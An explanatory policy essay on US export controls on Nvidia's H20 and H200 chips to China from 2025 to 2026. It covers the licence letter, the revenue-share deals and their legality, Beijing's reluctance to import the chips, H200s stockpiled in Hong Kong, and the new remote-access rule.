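Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in November 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. They based this estimate on satellite images of the site's cooling equipment and on Huawei's chip sales. The chips would equal about 81,000 H100s in computing speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025 would have had about two and a half times Horinger's computing speed and about 15 times its memory bandwidth. For inference with small batches and long texts, that would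 have been a large addition even by the standards of late 2026.

Huawei's chips are now good enough to serve a leading Chinese model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that with an average input of about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek had stored 97.2% of this input from earlier requests, so the chips had to process fewer than 3,000 new input tokens per request.

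DeepSeek's results answer doubts about the quality of Huawei's chips. They do not tell us whether China has enough of them.

### Efficient software, older chips and rented chips

Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, said H20 controls "didn't slow China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. But Chinese companies had bought about a million H20s before the licence requirement began in April 2025, so the models they released over the next few months are weak evidence of what a lasting ban would do.

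Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already made chips less effective as a point of control. Better algorithms let China do more with the chips it has, but they also raise the output of new chips. A company with efficient software therefore gains more from an extra thousand H20s than one with poor software.

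Smuggled chips are a more direct substitute, though mostly for training. In April 2025, Fist discussed estimates that around 100,000 restricted chips had been smuggled into China in the previous year, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). If these were all H100s, they would have had the computing speed of about 670,000 H20s but the memory bandwidth of only 84,000.

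Chinese companies could also rent chips from American cloud providers, which was legal in August 2025. Heim preferred this to selling H20s because the US could cut off a customer who misused the rented chips. This also makes renting unattractive to China, since a country that plans to run much of its economy on AI would not want a foreign government to be able to shut that AI off.

### Would a ban change the purpose of the controls?

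Heim accepted that the aim of stopping China from training frontier models was "still being achieved" with the H20 on sale, and supporters of the sales could argue that the controls had never had any other aim. But he was concerned that the line between training and deployment had become hard to draw, because models now generate text that helps to train their successors. Using H20s to serve users can also help training indirectly, by freeing better chips for it. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, made a similar point about Huawei's chips in 科技日报, saying that if more inference moves to them, companies can use some of their high-end chips to develop the next generation of models.

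Anton Leicht set out the most developed argument for the sales in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, although he was unsure whether he agreed with it. He argued that American policy had targeted frontier AI and left China's wider economy alone. China's strategy is to spread AI throughout its economy, which takes a lot of inference and relatively little frontier training. Chinese leaders could therefore see a ban on inference chips as an attack on their economic growth. They might respond by sabotaging American AI projects, starting a state-run AI programme, restricting rare materials or acting sooner against Taiwan. Leicht reasoned that if the US is already ahead, it has little to gain from provoking such a response.

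The earlier policy was broader than this account suggests. BIS had listed the deployment of advanced models among the dangers in 2023, and it cited inference when it restricted HBM in 2024. Leicht also admitted that he did not know how China would react. The Chinese government was warning companies against using the H20, which would be odd if it considered the supply vital. But he was right that limiting China's total computing would be a much broader policy than limiting frontier training, and critics of the H20 rarely acknowledged how much broader.

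Leicht's strongest counterargument was that H20 sales could undermine the Trump administration's goal of getting other countries to build on American AI technology. If H20s met part of China's demand at home, Huawei would have more chips to sell abroad, in competition with American ones.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Leicht expected Chinese factories to meet the country's demand for inference eventually, whatever the US did, so exports would make a difference for only a few years. He also doubted that deploying today's AI was worth very much. Clark expected very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, which would make those few years the most important. Heim was less certain, but he thought AI could become decisive within three or four years and saw too little benefit in the sales to justify the risk.

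## Why did Washington block the H20, then sell it for a share of revenue?

The Trump administration gave different reasons for the two decisions. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised to grant licences, arguing that Chinese developers should keep using American technology, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia then sold very few H20s, largely because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy them.

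### The April 2025 letter

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies based there. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a company that a given export now needs a licence. BIS can send one without publishing a new rule, so outsiders know the letter's terms mainly from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April.

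The notice's requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that matches the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS had dropped interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's links to other chips, from its test in 2023, and it had never before limited the memory bandwidth of a finished AI chip. The Commerce Department also restricted a rival chip, AMD's MI308, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

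The criteria matched what the critics had asked for, but the official reason did not. According to Nvidia, the government was worried that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia's notice mentions neither inference nor reasoning models. IFP's proposal cannot have prompted the letter, because IFP published it a few days after the government informed Nvidia. Anthropic and Somala had made their case a month earlier, but there is no direct evidence that they influenced the decision.

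Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge came to $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter.

### The supercomputer rule

Under an older rule, exporters need a licence for chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer, even if the chips are slow enough to escape the general limits. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 200 petaflops (200,000 TFLOPS) in 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The rule applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the customer will use the chips in such a system.

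IFP calculated how many H20s would reach the limit:

200,000 TFLOPS ÷ 74 TFLOPS = about 2,700 chips

These chips would fill 338 servers in 85 racks. The racks and the aisles between them would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the limit on volume. The buyers of the 1.3 million H20s on order would have had to spread them over nearly 500 sites to keep every site below the threshold. IFP thought this very unlikely because large clusters are more efficient.

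The 74 TFLOPS in this calculation is the H20's speed in TF32, a format that shortens numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. In full 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches only 44 TFLOPS, so about 4,500 chips would fit under the limit and the buyers would need about 290 sites. That is still implausible, but the higher chip limit weakens IFP's case against Tencent. At 30% to 50% of their rated speed, 4,500 H20s could have trained Hunyuan-Large in roughly four to seven months, so Tencent had less need to break the rule.

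After Nvidia's disclosure, IFP added a note saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia had disclosed only that the government saw a risk.

### The case for selling

Three months later, the administration "quietly reversed its policy" and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The chip had not changed. Licensing sales to named customers would give the government some control over who received it, but officials mostly defended the sales on other grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked them to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets.

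President Trump called the H20 "obsolete". That is a fair description of its value for training, but not of its memory bandwidth.

Lutnick's main argument, which he made on CNBC in July 2025, was that the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Most AI programmers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, the argument goes, Huawei's platform attracts fewer users and improves more slowly. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. Nvidia made similar arguments and said revenue from China helped pay for research in the US.

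The argument that Nvidia needs H20 sales to China to fund its research is weak. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, the company spent about $18.6 billion, or 8.6% of its revenue, on research and development. Its net income that year was $120 billion, even though it sold almost no H20s to China after April.

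The argument about Huawei is better, but it depends on what limits Huawei's sales. In 2025 Huawei was short of chip dies and memory, and Chinese companies wanted more AI chips than it could make. H20s sold in those conditions add to China's total supply and take few customers from Huawei. The sales could hurt Huawei more once it can meet demand, because developers who are used to CUDA might then stay with Nvidia.

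Critics replied that China would pursue self-reliance whatever the US sold it. China had set up a state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first broad American limits on AI chips. They expected Chinese companies to use H20s until Huawei caught up, after which the government would push them to switch. The main disagreement was over whether Chinese developers would choose their own chips, as Lutnick's argument requires, or the government would choose for them, as the critics expected.

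### The 15% deal and the law

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell their restricted chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. He said he had first asked for 20%. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the arrangement as a possible model for other companies. The payment did nothing to reduce the supercomputer risk that the government had cited in April, and if the sales posed no risk, Nvidia should not have needed a licence.

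Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and did not match the cost of any service. Washington's 15% share of H20 revenue also rises with the value of the goods and does not match the cost of any service. However, TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China is arguably not exported from any state.

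The second objection is that the payment violated the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS issues licences. The act bans fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The administration could have answered that the payment was voluntary and not a processing fee, but that is hard to accept if Nvidia could not get the licence without agreeing to pay. Nvidia was the most obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it wanted the licences.

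The government was slow to put the deal in writing. On 27 August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Fortune, Nvidia warned that such a request "may subject us to litigation".

The licensed sales produced little revenue to share. The government granted licences in August, and by January 2026 Nvidia had earned about $60 million from H20 sales under them, 1.3% of what it had earned from the chip in the quarter when the ban began. A 15% share of that $60 million would have been $9 million, compared with about $690 million per quarter if sales had returned to their earlier level.

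### Beijing turns the H20 down

H20 sales were low even though American licences were available, apparently because Chinese officials discouraged purchases. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including functions that could track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. The regulator offered no public proof, but the suspicion had some basis, since some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location and IFP had recommended the same in April. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders and contributed to this decision.

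Kress told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

This weakened the dependence argument, because the Chinese government overruled companies that had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s a few months earlier. But the April ban had just shown China that the US could cut off the supply overnight, so supporters of the sales can argue that the ban itself drove China away. The result is also a problem for the critics. If the H20 had been as vital to Chinese AI as Clark claimed, the Chinese government would have had a strong reason to accept it, unless it cared more about building up Huawei than about avoiding a shortage of a year or two.

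### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

The administration responded by offering a better chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, and is good at both training and inference.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, used the same dependence argument for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. He said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

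BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip stays below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth ("total DRAM bandwidth" in the rule).

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
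| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |

BIS seems to have set the limits just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which it names in the rule as an example along with the H200.

In January, a public rule on AI chips finally took memory bandwidth into account, but only to decide which licence applications get the more lenient review. IFP had proposed using bandwidth to decide which chips need a licence. The rule does not require a licence for any chip that didn't already need one, and the control on the H20 still rested on the letter of April 2025.

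The other conditions address several of the critics' complaints. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers, which responds to IFP's argument about scarce supply. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the US by an independent American laboratory. Military use is forbidden, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers. The exporter must also list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

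BIS also capped the total computing power of each chip model sent to China at half of what American customers have received of that model. This allows large H200 sales, because American companies bought so many, but would allow almost no sales of a chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and hardly sold in the US. A company can therefore no longer count on this lenient review for a chip made specially for China.

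The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, not as a fee set by the rule. The tariff applies when Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the US for the required testing. This arrangement is easier to defend than the 15% deal because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. It could still face a challenge because the chips enter the US only to be re-exported.

Many Republicans in Congress opposed the policy. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December that would give lawmakers 30 days' notice of AI chip sales to adversaries. The bill covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported. Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would weaken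 Trump's position against China, according to ArcaMax.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

BIS approved many H200 sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licence records that Mast's committee released on 19 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If all of them were H200s, their combined computing speed would be about four and a half times that of the H20s on order in 2025, and their combined memory bandwidth about four fifths. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

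In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

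By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

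This is close to the reverse of the American policy that critics attacked in 2025. The Chinese government was now willing to import some chips for training, where Huawei was weakest, but wanted to keep inference for its own industry. It evidently believed that Chinese chips were good enough for inference, or soon would be.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, for more than $35 billion at list prices. Lutnick was right that Chinese developers would be reluctant to give up American chips, but wrong to expect that reluctance to be decisive, because their government was prepared to leave them short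 of chips.

### Nvidia's halt and the remote-access rule

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed H200-generation chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. A 25% tariff on those sales would raise about $600 million, while 15% of the licensed H20 sales would have raised $9 million.

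The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $12,000 each, the price IFP assumed for the much weaker H20, $2.4 billion would buy only 200,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold, or Reuters' sources overstated the number of chips.

The US was also tightening access to chips outside China. On 15 November BIS released a rule on the remote use of advanced chips, in force from 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the export limits by renting computing power in third countries. It also brings the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips. In 2025 Heim had preferred renting to H20 sales, but the new rule treats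 renting itself as a gap. The data centres that ByteDance was building in Malaysia are an obvious example of what the rule is meant to cover.
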